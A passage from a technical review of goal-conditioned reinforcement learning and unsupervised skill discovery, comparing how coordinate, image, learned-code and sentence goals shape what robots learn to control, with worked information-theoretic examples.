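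These tasks reward 0 or −1 instead of the squared distance that Choi and colleagues used to connect goal-reaching with mutual information, but the argument carries over. Replace their Gaussian decoder with one that puts most of its probability evenly on the goals within the tolerance and spreads the rest thinly over the others. Its logarithm takes only two values, so the average is the 0-or-−1 reward times a positive number, plus a constant. (Targets near the edge of the square need a small correction, because part of the circle falls outside it.)

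### Control of the arm as a means

In the pushing task, the arm's final pose doesn't affect the reward, but the gripper has to push the box from the side facing away from the target. If the target is equally likely to lie in any of eight directions from the box, an observer who watches the gripper go round the box can tell the direction before the box moves, so the gripper's position at that moment carries 3 bits about the goal. Once the box has reached the target, the arm can go anywhere that doesn't disturb it, and its final pose may carry no information about the goal.

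The difference is clearer in sliding. The puck stops beyond the arm's reach, so the arm can influence it only through the strike. The policy has to get the gripper's speed and direction right at the moment of contact because it can't correct them afterwards. Similarly, in the hand tasks, when the goal is only a rotation, the block can sit anywhere in the palm, but the policy has to keep it in the hand because the fingers can't turn a block they have dropped.

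The reward in these tasks depends only on the object, not on the arm. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and added a term that encouraged the gripper to move towards the object, but agents trained with these rewards did not learn the tasks. With a reward of 0 or −1 and replayed goals, the same learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly. The policy therefore learns a good deal of control over the arm, namely the control needed to move objects, but it has no input for specifying a particular arm pose.

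### Walking robots that learn to pose

Skill learning allows a closer comparison, because researchers can change the decoder's input while keeping the robot the same. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach et al., 2018) gives the policy one of N equally likely codes z and trains a decoder q to predict the code from any single state s the robot visits. The policy's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), plus a bonus for acting randomly. The decoder receives the whole state in the basic version, but it can instead receive only f(s), a function the researcher chooses, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass. In this variant, f serves as the goal map φ, and training raises a lower bound on I(Z; f(S)).

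When the decoder received the whole state, the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. The ant, a four-legged robot with 111 numbers in its observation, learned to jump and to walk along curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. When the decoder received only the ant's centre of mass, the ant did better at visiting five waypoints in order.

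*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) later repeated the whole-state experiments with the original training settings and 50 skill codes. For a balancing pole, a car in a valley and a one-legged hopper, most of the skills solved the task, as in the original. The results were worse for the half-cheetah, where none of the 50 skills was useful. The robot held a fixed pose for entire attempts, sometimes lying on its back, even though the decoder's error indicated that training had succeeded at its objective.

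*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a robot's state moved between the start and end of an attempt after training with DIAYN or a related method, DADS. DADS, introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019), rewards skills whose next states are predictable from the code and differ between codes. On both the half-cheetah and the ant, the state moved less after training with either method than under a policy acting at random.

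The half-cheetahs that learned to run in 2018 are hard to reconcile with these results. One clue is that, in tests by Park, Choi and colleagues, skills from DIAYN and DADS became worse at jumping hurdles as training went from 500,000 attempts to 2 million. Shorter training may produce moving skills that longer training replaces with poses, though nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

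### Why poses are enough

An ant's four legs have eight joint angles. If it can hold each joint either bent or straight, it has 2⁸ = 256 poses available without taking a step. Fifty codes carry at most log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits, so the ant can get the maximum reward by holding a different pose for each code. Walking would let it reach many more distinguishable states, but would not increase the reward any further.

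Eysenbach and colleagues prove a small version of this for a square grid with two skills. Without the bonus for random actions, the objective reaches its maximum when each skill stays in its own half of the grid, whether the split is top and bottom or left and right. The same reasoning applies to any division that lets the decoder identify the skill from every state.

As in the fingertip example, distance doesn't matter, so two leg angles one degree apart work as well as two places ten metres apart, provided the decoder can distinguish them. Training then tends to settle on the first solution it finds, and holding still is easier to learn than walking.

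The reward also gives the robot little reason to explore. Božić and colleagues show this by repeating a calculation by Víctor Campos and colleagues. In a state that the decoder already links to one skill, the reward is log N for N skill codes, or 5.64 bits with 50 codes. In a state the decoder has never seen, it can at best guess evenly among the skills, so the reward is zero. An ant that tries a few steps and lands in an unfamiliar state therefore earns less than one that stays in its pose.

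The hopper and the balancing pole learn to stay upright because falling over ends the attempt. All the fallen states look much alike, so a decoder can't tell the skills apart by how the robot fell, and the robot has to stay upright to get any reward. The half-cheetah's attempts continue when it is on its back. Božić and colleagues argue that switching skills within an attempt would help, because a robot stuck on its back could do little to make its later skills distinguishable and would get less reward, but they didn't test this.

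### Decoding skills from position only

A common remedy is to let the decoder see only the robot's x and y position on the ground, which researchers call the x-y prior. A robot that only changes its pose at its starting spot has the same x and y for every code, so I(Z; f(S)) is zero. To get the maximum of 5.64 bits from 50 codes, it has to go to a recognisably different place for each code.

Sharma and colleagues found that DIAYN needed the x-y prior to learn competitive navigation skills for the ant. They also found that the prior made DADS skills more repeatable, so that one code led to much the same path each time. *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) gives the prior to every method it compares on the ant because, it reports, neither DIAYN nor DADS had learned skills that spread over the ground without the prior.

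Many experiments that use the x-y prior also hide x and y from the policy. This doesn't change what the reward covers, but it forces the policy to move the same way wherever the robot is.

The prior determines which features earn reward but not how far the robot goes, because the reward still doesn't depend on distance. In experiments by Park, Choi and colleagues, DIAYN with both changes still failed to learn skills that travelled far across the ground. They measured coverage by counting the ground cells, each one unit by one unit, that 200 random attempts entered. Their method covered more cells than every competing method, including those that used hand-picked features, for both the ant and a humanoid.

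Even over the chosen coordinates, control may not extend beyond the region that training covered. In a toy world whose state is just x and y, Park, Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN in ten-step episodes, with each step moving the agent at most one unit along each axis. They then drew goals from larger and larger squares and allowed 100 steps to reach each goal. The version of DIAYN that hides the agent's position from the policy reached every goal within 10 units along each axis. Its success rate was 80% when the square extended to 20 units, 35% at 40 and 15% at 80. Their own method stayed at 100% up to 40 units and reached 92% at 80.

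Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an ordinary goal-conditioned agent on goals up to 10 metres away along each axis and tested it at distances of up to 30 metres. Its performance dropped suddenly outside the training region, while planning with DADS skills degraded smoothly.

Under the x-y prior, an ant gets no reward for spinning on the spot or for flipping over and landing where it started, so it has no incentive to learn these behaviours. Park, Choi and colleagues point out this limitation and add that someone has to know in advance which coordinates matter.

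### Replacing the coordinates with a measure of distance

The alternative that Park, Choi and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, gives up mutual information and rewards distance travelled. Write ψ for a learned function that turns a state into a few numbers (they call it φ, but it isn't a goal map). The code z is a direction in the space of those numbers, and the objective is

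maximise E[(ψ(s_T) − ψ(s₀)) · z], subject to ‖ψ(x) − ψ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The reward is large when an attempt moves ψ far in the direction of the code. Without the constraint, training could do this by inflating ψ while the robot stood still. The constraint keeps ψ from changing by more than the state does, so the robot has to change its state a lot to earn a large reward. If changing a leg pose moves the state by 3 units and a long walk moves it by 30, the pose can earn at most 3 per unit of code length and the walk at most 30.

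Even when ψ was trained on the ant without a list of coordinates, it learned to follow x and y, because those can grow the most. It barely correlated with the joint angles of the legs, which have to swing back and forth for the ant to keep going in one direction. As with the arm in the pushing task, the policy controls the legs closely, but only to move something else. A version with 16 separate codes learned a more varied set of skills: five for walking, six for turning, three for posing and two for flipping.

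The researcher still has to choose units here. Adding metres to radians only makes sense after scaling, and Park, Choi and colleagues scale each number in the state by how much it varies over 10,000 attempts by a random policy. Making a joint angle's units ten times finer would make a change of pose count ten times as much, and could lead agents to learn poses again. Park, Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that distances between states may mean little when the agent sees only camera images.

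The robot arm experiments used hand-picked features again. Every method considered only the object, to allow a fair comparison with an existing method that rewards mutual information between the robot's own state and its surroundings. The distance-based method moved the object in the most varied directions and learned to pick it up without a task reward. This shows that distance can replace mutual information once the features have been chosen, but not that distance would have singled out the object by itself.

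The trained ant can also be given position goals, although the method takes a full state as its goal. The goal is a copy of the ant's current state with x and y replaced by the target's. Because the remaining numbers match the current state, the code z points only towards a change of position. This turns a full-state goal into a coordinate goal after training, but someone still has to know which numbers are the coordinates.

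Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, replace the fixed units with a learned distance that is larger for state changes that are harder to achieve with the current skills. As the robot masters an easy change, such as moving its own arm, the reward for that change shrinks, so harder changes become relatively more rewarding. In six manipulation and locomotion environments, their method learned to move objects without supervision and significantly outperformed earlier methods.

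Choi and colleagues kept the standard goal-reaching setup but let the decoder learn a separate spread σ for each coordinate, so that training chose how heavily to weight each one. In a world where wind pushes a point along one coordinate but not the other, the learned spread was 0.368 for the calm coordinate and 1.648 for the windy one. Errors in the calm coordinate were therefore penalized several times as heavily, and the agent concentrated on the coordinate it could control. With ten coordinates, it learned to reach goals in the calm direction faster than an agent with a fixed spread.

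One rule favours changes that are hard to make, and the other favours coordinates that are easy to control. Which is better depends on why a feature is hard to control. Moving a block takes skill that an agent can acquire, so extra reward for it is useful. Extra reward for changes in the wind would not help, because the agent cannot learn to control them.

### Does the choice only make learning easier?

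Restricting skill learning to x and y changes which policies are best, so it does more than make learning easier. A policy that gets the full log₂ N bits from x and y also gets them from the whole state, which includes x and y. But fifty poses held on one spot earn the maximum under the whole-state objective and zero under the x-y prior. The prior therefore removes such poses from the set of best policies and keeps the policies that travel. Longer training on the whole state can't do this, because that objective rewards both equally. The half-cheetahs that held fixed poses with a nearly perfect decoder had therefore learned the whole-state objective.

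If pushing goals covered the full state, each would specify where the arm has to be as well as the box. Suppose the box takes 30 steps to arrive and the arm then needs another 10 to get into its pose. With a reward of −1 per step until success, the best policy would get a return of −40 for the full-state goal and −30 for the box goal. If the goal also gave the gripper's final position, with targets spread over a square of the same size and the same 7 cm tolerance, perfect success would require about 2.5 more bits of control.

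Learning speed can change a great deal while the goal map stays fixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same object-position goals with and without replaying failed attempts, and without replay their learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks. They also found that the arm learned faster when it trained on many target positions than on one, even when only that one mattered. Tasks in the public suite vary widely in difficulty, and the length of the goal is a poor guide to it. Plappert and colleagues call fingertip placement, whose goal has 15 numbers, relatively easy, but they could not fully solve the pen task, whose goal has seven. Moving the gripper and pushing the box both have three-number goals, but moving the gripper was so easy that even partly broken programs sometimes learned it.

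The form of the reward can affect both how easily an agent learns and which behaviour is best, which makes the two harder to separate. With replayed attempts, Plappert and colleagues found that a 0-or-−1 reward generally worked better than a reward based on distance. They say that the 0-or-−1 reward is easier for the learner to predict, and that the distance reward favours going straight for the goal when it might be better to grasp the object properly first. The distance reward can therefore change which behaviour is best, even though the goal map is the same.

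A cleaner test would train one algorithm twice on the same robot and the same experience, changing only whether goals cover the full state or a few coordinates. Training from recorded data suits this because neither agent could gain an advantage by exploring better. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable data, with 85 datasets in 8 types of environment that cover walking, manipulation and drawing. The test would have to record what each agent does with the rest of the state, as well as its success at the named coordinates. If the theory is right, both agents should put the box in place when training goes well, but only the full-state agent should move the arm into a requested pose.

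Hand-picked coordinates also have to be measured. A simulator already stores the box's position, but when Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their lifting policy to a physical robot, they had to train a separate neural network to estimate the position from the robot's head camera. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

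## What do agents learn to control when goals are images or learned codes?

A designer who doesn't want to pick coordinates can use an image as the goal, such as a photograph of how a room should look. The agent's reward then depends on how closely the camera's view matches the photograph, and the goal map φ is the camera, which turns the full state into an image. Other methods train a neural network to learn φ, so goals become short lists of numbers. Neither approach needs hand-picked coordinates, but they reward control over different things.

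### What the camera sees

In the room with nine floor cells, a box on one of four shelves and five lamps, suppose the camera shows the shelves, three of the lamps and four of the floor cells. A picture can show the box in four places, the lamps in eight patterns, and the robot in one of four cells or not at all, which makes 4 × 8 × 5 = 160 pictures. Goal-space empowerment is log₂ 160, or about 7.32 bits, compared with 2 bits for goals about the box and 10.17 for the whole room. If the box hides one of the lamps when it is on the top shelf, only 140 pictures remain and empowerment drops to 7.13 bits. A lamp outside the frame counts only if its light falls on something inside the frame. A single still also leaves out speed, so a pendulum hanging at rest looks the same as one swinging through its lowest point.

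The reward also needs a distance between images. The simplest is the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels, which amounts to a Gaussian decoder with the same spread for every pixel. Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a black box covering 64 pixels and a black robot arm covering 400 against a white wall. A box on the wrong shelf adds 128 to the squared distance, 64 where it is and 64 where it should be. An arm in the wrong place adds up to 800. A passing cloud that darkens the picture by 0.2 adds about 160, more than the misplaced box. The box also adds 128 whether it is one shelf away from the right place or three, so the reward doesn't indicate which way the robot should move it.

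Clouds don't change empowerment, because the weather carries no information about the agent's goal. The pixel reward does penalise them, though, and such penalties can change which behaviour is best. If a television in the frame shows random black and white pixels in the goal picture and again at the end of the attempt, the expected squared error is ½ per pixel. If the robot parks a mid-grey arm in front of the screen, the error is always ¼ per pixel. The best policy may therefore be to cover the television, even though this gives the robot no more control over anything the goals specify.

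### Compressing images into codes

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, which compares short codes instead of pixels. An exploring policy first collects images, and a variational autoencoder learns from them. Its encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from those numbers. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by β, on the information in the code. A policy then learns to get from one code to another. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) summarises the reward as −‖z − z_g‖, the negative of the straight-line distance between the code of the current view and the code of the goal. During practice, RIG draws goal codes at random from the autoencoder's distribution. A user can later supply a real picture, which the encoder converts into a code.

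When goals are learned codes, the encoder is the goal map, and its loss doesn't measure control. The code includes a feature if the feature reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the encoding penalty. Overall brightness takes a single number to encode and affects every pixel, so the code will almost certainly include it, even when it depends on the weather, which the robot can't control. The code may leave out the position of a small box that rarely moved while the images were being collected, and then the reward doesn't depend on where the box is. Codes weight the features they include more equally than pixels do. The penalty pushes the numbers in the code towards a similar spread, so the position of a box can count about as much as the pose of a much larger arm.

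RIG can also set goals that the agent can't reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing goals in this way assumes the agent can reach every state in the collected data at any time. If the images came from days with different objects on the table, many imagined goals will show an object that isn't there today. Like the goals behind the locked door, these goals raise H(G) without adding any control. The 2019 method conditions its goals on the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes this as a partial fix because the method includes no physical reasoning.

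DISCERN, the method of *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), stays closer to the mutual information between the goal image and the image the agent achieves. Its reward is based on log q(s_g | s_T), the log-probability of the goal image s_g given the final image s_T. Computing a probability for every possible image is impractical, so DISCERN uses a network that converts images to codes and compares the final image with the true goal and some decoys. The reward is high when the true goal is the closest match. Mapping the log-probability into the range from 0 to 1 worked better than using it directly, so the trained reward is no longer exactly a lower bound on the mutual information.

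DISCERN and RIG treat clouds differently. If the agent can't influence brightness, then brightness doesn't help to identify the true goal, so DISCERN's codes gain nothing from including it. RIG's codes include it because it helps to reconstruct images.

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) addresses the other half of the formula, H(G), the entropy of the goals. Its goals are full observations, and it shows that covering as many states as possible is equivalent to reaching goals well while keeping H(G) high. The algorithm favors rarely visited states when it chooses goals. Under regularity conditions, the paper proves that the goals become uniform over all valid states, even when those states aren't known in advance. In a room with a full view, this spreads practice evenly over 1,152 arrangements, and only 2 of the 10.17 bits are about the box.

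### Objects and the robot's own arm

When the images show both the arm and the box, a robot can greatly reduce its image distance to the goal without touching the box. In the pixel example, a misplaced arm and a misplaced box together give a distance of 928, and moving the arm to match the picture removes 800 of that, or 86%. A falling image distance is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned to move objects, so a test has to measure the objects separately.

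DISCERN's objective is more exposed to this problem in one respect. With 63 decoys, the multiple-choice test can credit at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the arm's pose differs in each of the 64 pictures, an agent that copies only the pose earns all 6 bits and gains nothing by also moving the box. The ant used the same shortcut to earn the maximum reward by holding fifty poses. A reward based on the distance between codes does not saturate like this, since a misplaced box still lowers it after the arm matches, provided the code represents the box.

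The door experiment in *Skew-Fit* is better evidence of control over an object. A physical robot learned to open a door from camera images alone, without a hand-designed reward, and it can't match a picture of an open door by posing in front of a closed one. Pong and colleagues also report that their goal distributions, combined with existing goal-reaching methods, outperformed various earlier methods on public image-based tasks. In both the door experiment and these tasks, the reward depends on the arm as well as the object, so a robot given a picture of an open door is also rewarded for matching the arm's pose in the picture.

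### Learning how much each coordinate should count

The learned spreads of Choi and colleagues, which gave a windy coordinate less weight than a calm one, follow from the logarithm of their decoder:

log q(g|s) = Σᵢ [ −(gᵢ − sᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) − log σᵢ ] + constant

A large σᵢ reduces the penalty for errors but lowers the reward through the −log σᵢ term. For a given policy, the best value is σᵢ² = E(gᵢ − sᵢ)², so σᵢ matches the agent's typical error in that coordinate. The policy then trains on a reward that divides each squared error by 2σᵢ². If it gets better at one coordinate, σᵢ shrinks and the penalty for errors there grows, which gives the policy more incentive to improve.

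In Choi and colleagues' windy world, which has two coordinates, a random force of up to 40 units pushes the point along one axis at every step. The arena runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The learned spreads (σ) are 0.368 for the calm coordinate and 1.648 for the windy one, so the reward penalizes an error in the calm coordinate about 20 times as heavily as an equal error in the windy one. (Their own summary of the reward divides by σ instead of σ², which gives a factor of 4.5.) The spread of 1.648 looks like the error of a point with very little control. If position and goal were unrelated, the typical error would be about 1.2 if both were spread evenly over the arena, and about 1.7 if the wind pinned the point against the walls.

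In the ten-dimensional version, the maximum force rises in equal steps from 0 on the first axis to 99 on the last, where the point mostly bounces around. With learned spreads, the agent learned faster on the calm axis because it spent less effort on errors it could not correct.

A large spread reduces the influence of the wind but does not remove it. If goals are uniform along each axis, the calm coordinate adds about 1 bit to the lower bound and the windy one adds about −1.2 bits. True mutual information can't be negative, but the bound can, because the decoder still has to centre its guess on the point's position even where that position is useless. The method also doesn't distinguish wind from inexperience, so it gives less weight to a box that the robot has not yet learned to push, just when the robot needs an incentive to practise with it.

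Choi and colleagues also let the decoder learn which combinations of the observed numbers to use as goals. They scrambled a point's position s in the plane with a random matrix W, so that the agent observed o = Ws, and centred the decoder on Ao, where A is a learned matrix. Training recovered the two real directions of movement, up to rotation and reflection, even when the observation had ten numbers. The learned goal space is smaller than the observation, but the agent loses no control because all ten numbers are mixtures of the point's two coordinates.

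When the decoder is a neural network, the codes can become much easier to tell apart without matching the movements a person would ask for. In one test, a simulated humanoid had 1,000 skill codes, and the decoder identified the right one 10% of the time. When Choi and colleagues added a version of the replay trick, which relabels an attempt with a code that fits where it ended, accuracy rose to 76%. By Fano's inequality, a standard link between error rates and information, these accuracies imply at least about 0.5 and 6.8 bits of control. They also used the decoder to translate snapshots of expert walkers moving at various speeds into codes, then checked whether the policy moved at those speeds. With replay, the squared error in velocity rose from 0.325 to 1.569, so the agent became worse at moving at a requested speed even though its control in bits increased greatly.

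### Codes that ignore what the agent can't affect

A learned decoder has no use for a feature that tells it nothing about the skill, which suggests that skill learning should discard irrelevant features by itself. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, work out when this is true. They split the state into three parts, with dynamics

p(s′|s,a) = p(y′|y,w,a) · p(w′|w) · p(e′|e)

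The controllable part, y, responds to actions. The part w doesn't respond to actions but changes their effects. The part e neither responds to actions nor affects y. For a robot pushing a box on a table, y could be the positions of the robot and the box, w a fan that sometimes blows the box sideways, and e a television in the corner. Bastankhah and colleagues use "control-relevant" for y and w together and "control-irrelevant" for e.

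Their theorem states that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores e completely. The proof starts from the chain rule. Write X₊ for the control-relevant part of the later state and E₊ for the irrelevant part. Then

I(Z; S₊ | s₀) = I(Z; E₊ | s₀) + I(Z; X₊ | E₊, s₀)

The first term is zero, because the television's future doesn't depend on the skill. In the second term, a skill that responds to the television might be easier to recognise for some final pictures than for others. Bastankhah and colleagues take the final picture with the highest information and build a new policy that ignores the real screen and acts as if the television were on its way to that picture. The television doesn't affect the box, so the new policy moves the box exactly as the old one did when the television ended on that picture, and it carries at least as much information as the old one. An older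 result on Markov decision processes turns this policy, which depends on the time, into one that depends only on the current state.

The theorem does not rule out other optimal skills. Suppose the television alternates between red and blue. Skill A goes left if the screen is red at the start and right if it is blue, and skill B does the opposite. From any start, the two skills end on opposite sides, so they carry 1 bit, the same as "always left" and "always right". But a decoder for A and B has to use the screen's color to tell them apart.

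To exclude such cases, Bastankhah and colleagues add two assumptions. First, two states share a code exactly when they lead to the same probabilities over skills. Second, among policies that produce the same distribution of future states, training picks the one whose actions depend least on the state. With these assumptions, and a noise process that can get from any of its values to any other, they conclude that the learned codes ignore e.

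Read literally, the assumption about policies is too weak for the proof. Skill A sends the robot to different sides depending on the colour, and no policy that ignores the television produces the same distribution, so there is no simpler policy to compare it with. The proof needs the stronger assumption that training chooses a set of skills that ignores e whenever such a set is optimal. Whether training does this in practice is an empirical question.

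### Tests with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues added random numbers to the observations in three simulated environments. The numbers were correlated over time and had no effect on anything else.

| Environment | Original observation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, a point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen, seen through a camera | 64 × 64 pixels in colour | 10 × 10 pixels in colour |

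When one input at a time was changed after training, the variance of the learned code was roughly 1,000 times larger, or more, for the control-relevant inputs than for the noise. Because variance is squared, this means the code typically moved at least 30 times as far. In PointMaze, a linear formula could recover the point's x and y almost perfectly from the code, so the code had not become insensitive to everything. In all three environments, agents that learned a task from the frozen codes earned substantially more reward than agents that learned from the raw noisy observations.

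The result held without any of the regularisation that the theory calls for. To check that small networks weren't the reason, Bastankhah and colleagues enlarged the policy from two layers to five, the decoder to eight layers and the skill code from 2 numbers to 16, and the codes in PointMaze still ignored the noise. They had trained the skills with METRA, a successor to the distance-based method of Park, Choi and colleagues. METRA limits how far the code can move in one step, so a code that followed the noise would waste part of its allowance on movement that earns no reward. That may explain the invariance better than the theorem does, and it would not carry over to every skill-learning method. (The link between METRA and mutual information itself rests on later work that argues the two objectives are equivalent.)

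Codes learned in other ways were more fragile. AC-State learns codes by predicting which action led from one observation towards a later one. In a maze with one noise dimension, its codes largely ignored the noise when the policy that collected the data did too, but encoded more of it as the policy reacted more to it. Bisimulation, which gives similar codes to states with similar rewards and futures, picked up noise that was correlated over time, because its model of the future could predict it. When the reward depended only on x, its codes also became much less sensitive to y, although the agent could control both.

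### What the learned codes leave out

Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish the code for where a skill starts from the code for where it ends. The forward code groups states that have the same possible futures, and the backward code groups states that the same policies reach. They argue that the backward code is suitable for representing goals, since a policy trained to reach one state will also reach any other state with the same backward code.

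A door may be open or locked at random, whatever the agent does. Any policy that reaches the open door is equally good at reaching the locked one, so the two states share a backward code. A goal given in that code can't specify which state is wanted. The forward codes differ because the agent can reach more states from an open door. Merging the two kinds of code can eliminate control. In a small example, two end states had matching forward codes, and forcing them to share a backward code as well cut empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero.

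Even both codes together can miss a difference that matters for control. In the counterexample, every policy reaches two states, H and K, equally often. From either state, action 1 always leads to state J and action 2 always leads to state L. Action 0 leads to J 20% of the time from H and 50% from K, and otherwise to L. An agent maximising empowerment uses only actions 1 and 2, because action 0 mixes their outcomes, so the codes miss the difference between H and K. The agent loses nothing if later rewards depend only on reaching J or L, since it can go straight to the better one. It does lose something if actions 1 and 2 use far more energy than action 0.

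The codes capture every control-relevant feature when the relevant dynamics are deterministic and any two states can both be reached in n steps from some common starting state. Bastankhah and colleagues solved 50 random five-state worlds of this kind and found that no two states in the same world shared a backward code.

All of this theory assumes that the agent observes the full state, which most cameras don't capture. The kitchen results suggest that the invariance holds when the observation is an image, but the noise there was a visible patch of pixels. If an unseen fan moved the box, the codes could not represent the fan, and the theorem does not establish what they would represent instead.

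### Goal spaces that grow

*Hierarchical Empowerment* leaves the features alone and changes how far the goals extend. The goal space is a box, with a centre and a half-width for each coordinate, and goals are changes relative to the starting state. The method chooses the box to maximise

H(Z|s₀) + E[ log N(h(s₀) + z ; sₙ, σ₀) ]

where N is the Gaussian decoder, h is the goal map, z is the goal and sₙ is the state the agent ends in. A larger box raises the entropy, while goals that the agent misses lower the second term. Training alternates between practising on goals in and around the current box and adjusting the box to what the agent can now reach. The ceiling H(G), fixed by the designer in ordinary goal-reaching, therefore rises as the agent improves.

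A one-dimensional example shows where the box stops growing. Suppose the agent reaches any goal within 10 metres exactly and stops at 10 metres when the goal is farther away. With σ₀ = 1.75, the value used to score the ant's smallest goal spaces, the best half-width is about 12.6 metres, so some goals remain out of reach. With σ₀ = 0.4, it is about 10.6 metres. If the agent can't move along a coordinate at all, the best half-width is σ₀√3, or about 3 metres for σ₀ = 1.75, however long the training lasts. The rule therefore widens the goal range along coordinates the agent can control and keeps it small along the others.

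To reach distant goals, the method stacks several such agents, and each one's actions are goals for the level below. The bottom policy might have 20 motor actions to reach its goal, and the next level might set 10 such goals to reach its own. With three levels of skills and a further policy on top, the ant learned to travel to goals in an 800 by 800 square, and the longest trips took more than 13 minutes. The square is 40,000 times the area that DIAYN's ant covered in its published results. The number of bits needed for perfect success grew much less, because the tolerance grew too. It rose from about 7.3 in the smallest ant test, a 40 by 40 square with a tolerance of 1.8, to about 11.1 in the largest, with a tolerance of 9.6.

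In all of these tests, a researcher had chosen the goal features, either the x and y of the ant's torso or the x of the half-cheetah's. The box shape makes other goal features difficult to use. If goals included both position and velocity, the agent might be able to reach a new position but not at every velocity in the current box. The box might then stop growing. The same happens in a maze. It also happens when goals are raw images, because most combinations of pixel values don't correspond to any real scene. The method also needs a model of the world's dynamics to train the higher levels.

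### Which learned goals narrow the rewarded control?

| Goals stated as | Features that earn reward | Features the agent can't affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Everything in the frame, by area and contrast | Add to the penalty |
| RIG codes | Whatever helps to rebuild the collected images | Stay in if they change many pixels |
| DISCERN codes | Whatever helps to pick out the goal | Have no value for the code |
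| Coordinates with learned spreads | The chosen coordinates, weighted by accuracy | Keep a small weight |
| Backward skill codes | What the agent's choices can change | Drop out, under the extra assumptions |
| A growing box | The chosen coordinates, over a growing range | Keep a short range |

Learned spreads and skill codes narrow the list of features, but this barely reduces the amount of control that earns reward. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the maximum of I(Z; S₊) is the same with and without the irrelevant features. If someone puts a television in the room with the lamps, full-state empowerment is still 10.17 bits. A code that drops the television still rewards all 10.17 bits, over five times as much as goals about the box alone would. Removing the lamps from the goals would reduce this amount, but the robot can control the lamps, so a method that keeps whatever is controllable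 would keep them.

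## What do agents learn to control when goals are sentences?

An instruction describes a set of acceptable final states. In the room with the box and the five lamps, "turn on lamp 3" fits 576 of the 1,152 states, and an agent succeeds by ending in any of them. A coordinate goal with a tolerance also describes a set of states, but the sets for different instructions usually overlap, unlike those for distant coordinate targets. For example, a single final state can satisfy "turn on lamp 3", "put the box on the top shelf" and "stand by the door".

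Sentences can name almost any feature a person can describe, including counts, relations between objects and the order of events. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* treats a goal as a set of whole trajectories, so a goal can be "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" or "never enter the room". If the state includes a record of its history, these goals become sets of states.

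The goal map for a family of instructions is a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each instruction. With five lamps and the ten instructions "lamp 1 on", "lamp 1 off" and so on, the answers distinguish all 32 lamp patterns, so goal-space empowerment is 5 bits. But an agent can obey any one of the ten instructions with only one bit of control, by turning all the lamps on or all of them off.

### What success at instructions certifies

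Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, who wrote *Goal Revelation*, prove a lower limit on control that needs only three numbers. N is the number of instructions, each equally likely. P is the success rate, the probability that a trajectory satisfies the instruction the agent received. K is the average number of the N instructions that a trajectory satisfies, whether or not the agent received them. Their result, which they call the satisfaction floor, is

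I(G; ξ | s) ≥ d(P ‖ K/N), where d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q))

Here ξ is the trajectory and s is the starting state, so the left side is goal revelation, the number of bits the trajectory carries about the instruction. The original result is about a person's goals, but the mathematics is the same for an agent that receives instructions.

If we pair each of many recorded attempts with an instruction drawn at random, K/N is the share of pairs that count as successes. The floor is positive when the agent's real success rate differs from K/N.

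According to the paper, Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the mathematical derivations, so the proof deserves a check. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of real and shuffled pairs of instruction and trajectory. By a more general form of the data-processing inequality, this divergence cannot increase when each pair is replaced with one bit that records whether the trajectory satisfies the instruction. Among real pairs, the bit is 1 with probability P. Among shuffled pairs, it is 1 with probability K/N, because a trajectory satisfies K of the N instructions on average and each instruction is equally likely. The divergence between the bit's two distributions is therefore d(P ‖ K/N), which is at most the mutual information. Every step is standard and the proof is sound. It also extends to instructions with unequal probabilities if the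 success rate of shuffled pairs replaces K/N.

### Ten instructions, one switch

When the ten lamp instructions are judged by the final state, every pattern satisfies exactly five of them, because each lamp is either on or off. K/N is therefore ½, and an agent that always succeeds gets d(1 ‖ ½) = 1 bit. With 32 instructions that each specify the state of all five lamps, every pattern satisfies exactly one, so K/N is 1/32 and perfect success certifies 5 bits.

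The 1-bit minimum is achievable. If one switch controls all five lamps, the agent can produce only two patterns, all on and all off, which gives it 1 bit of control. It still succeeds at all ten instructions, because it can obey "lamp 3 on" by turning every lamp on and "lamp 5 off" by turning every lamp off.

With the original wiring, agents that always succeed can differ in how much the final state reveals about the instruction. An agent that sets the named lamp and leaves the other four in a random pattern also reveals exactly 1 bit. An agent that lights only the named lamp when told to turn it on, and all the lamps except the named one when told to turn it off, ends in a different pattern for each instruction and reveals log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

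Instructions that name several lamps require an agent to produce more lamp patterns. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of patterns an agent could produce and still obey every instruction in the family.

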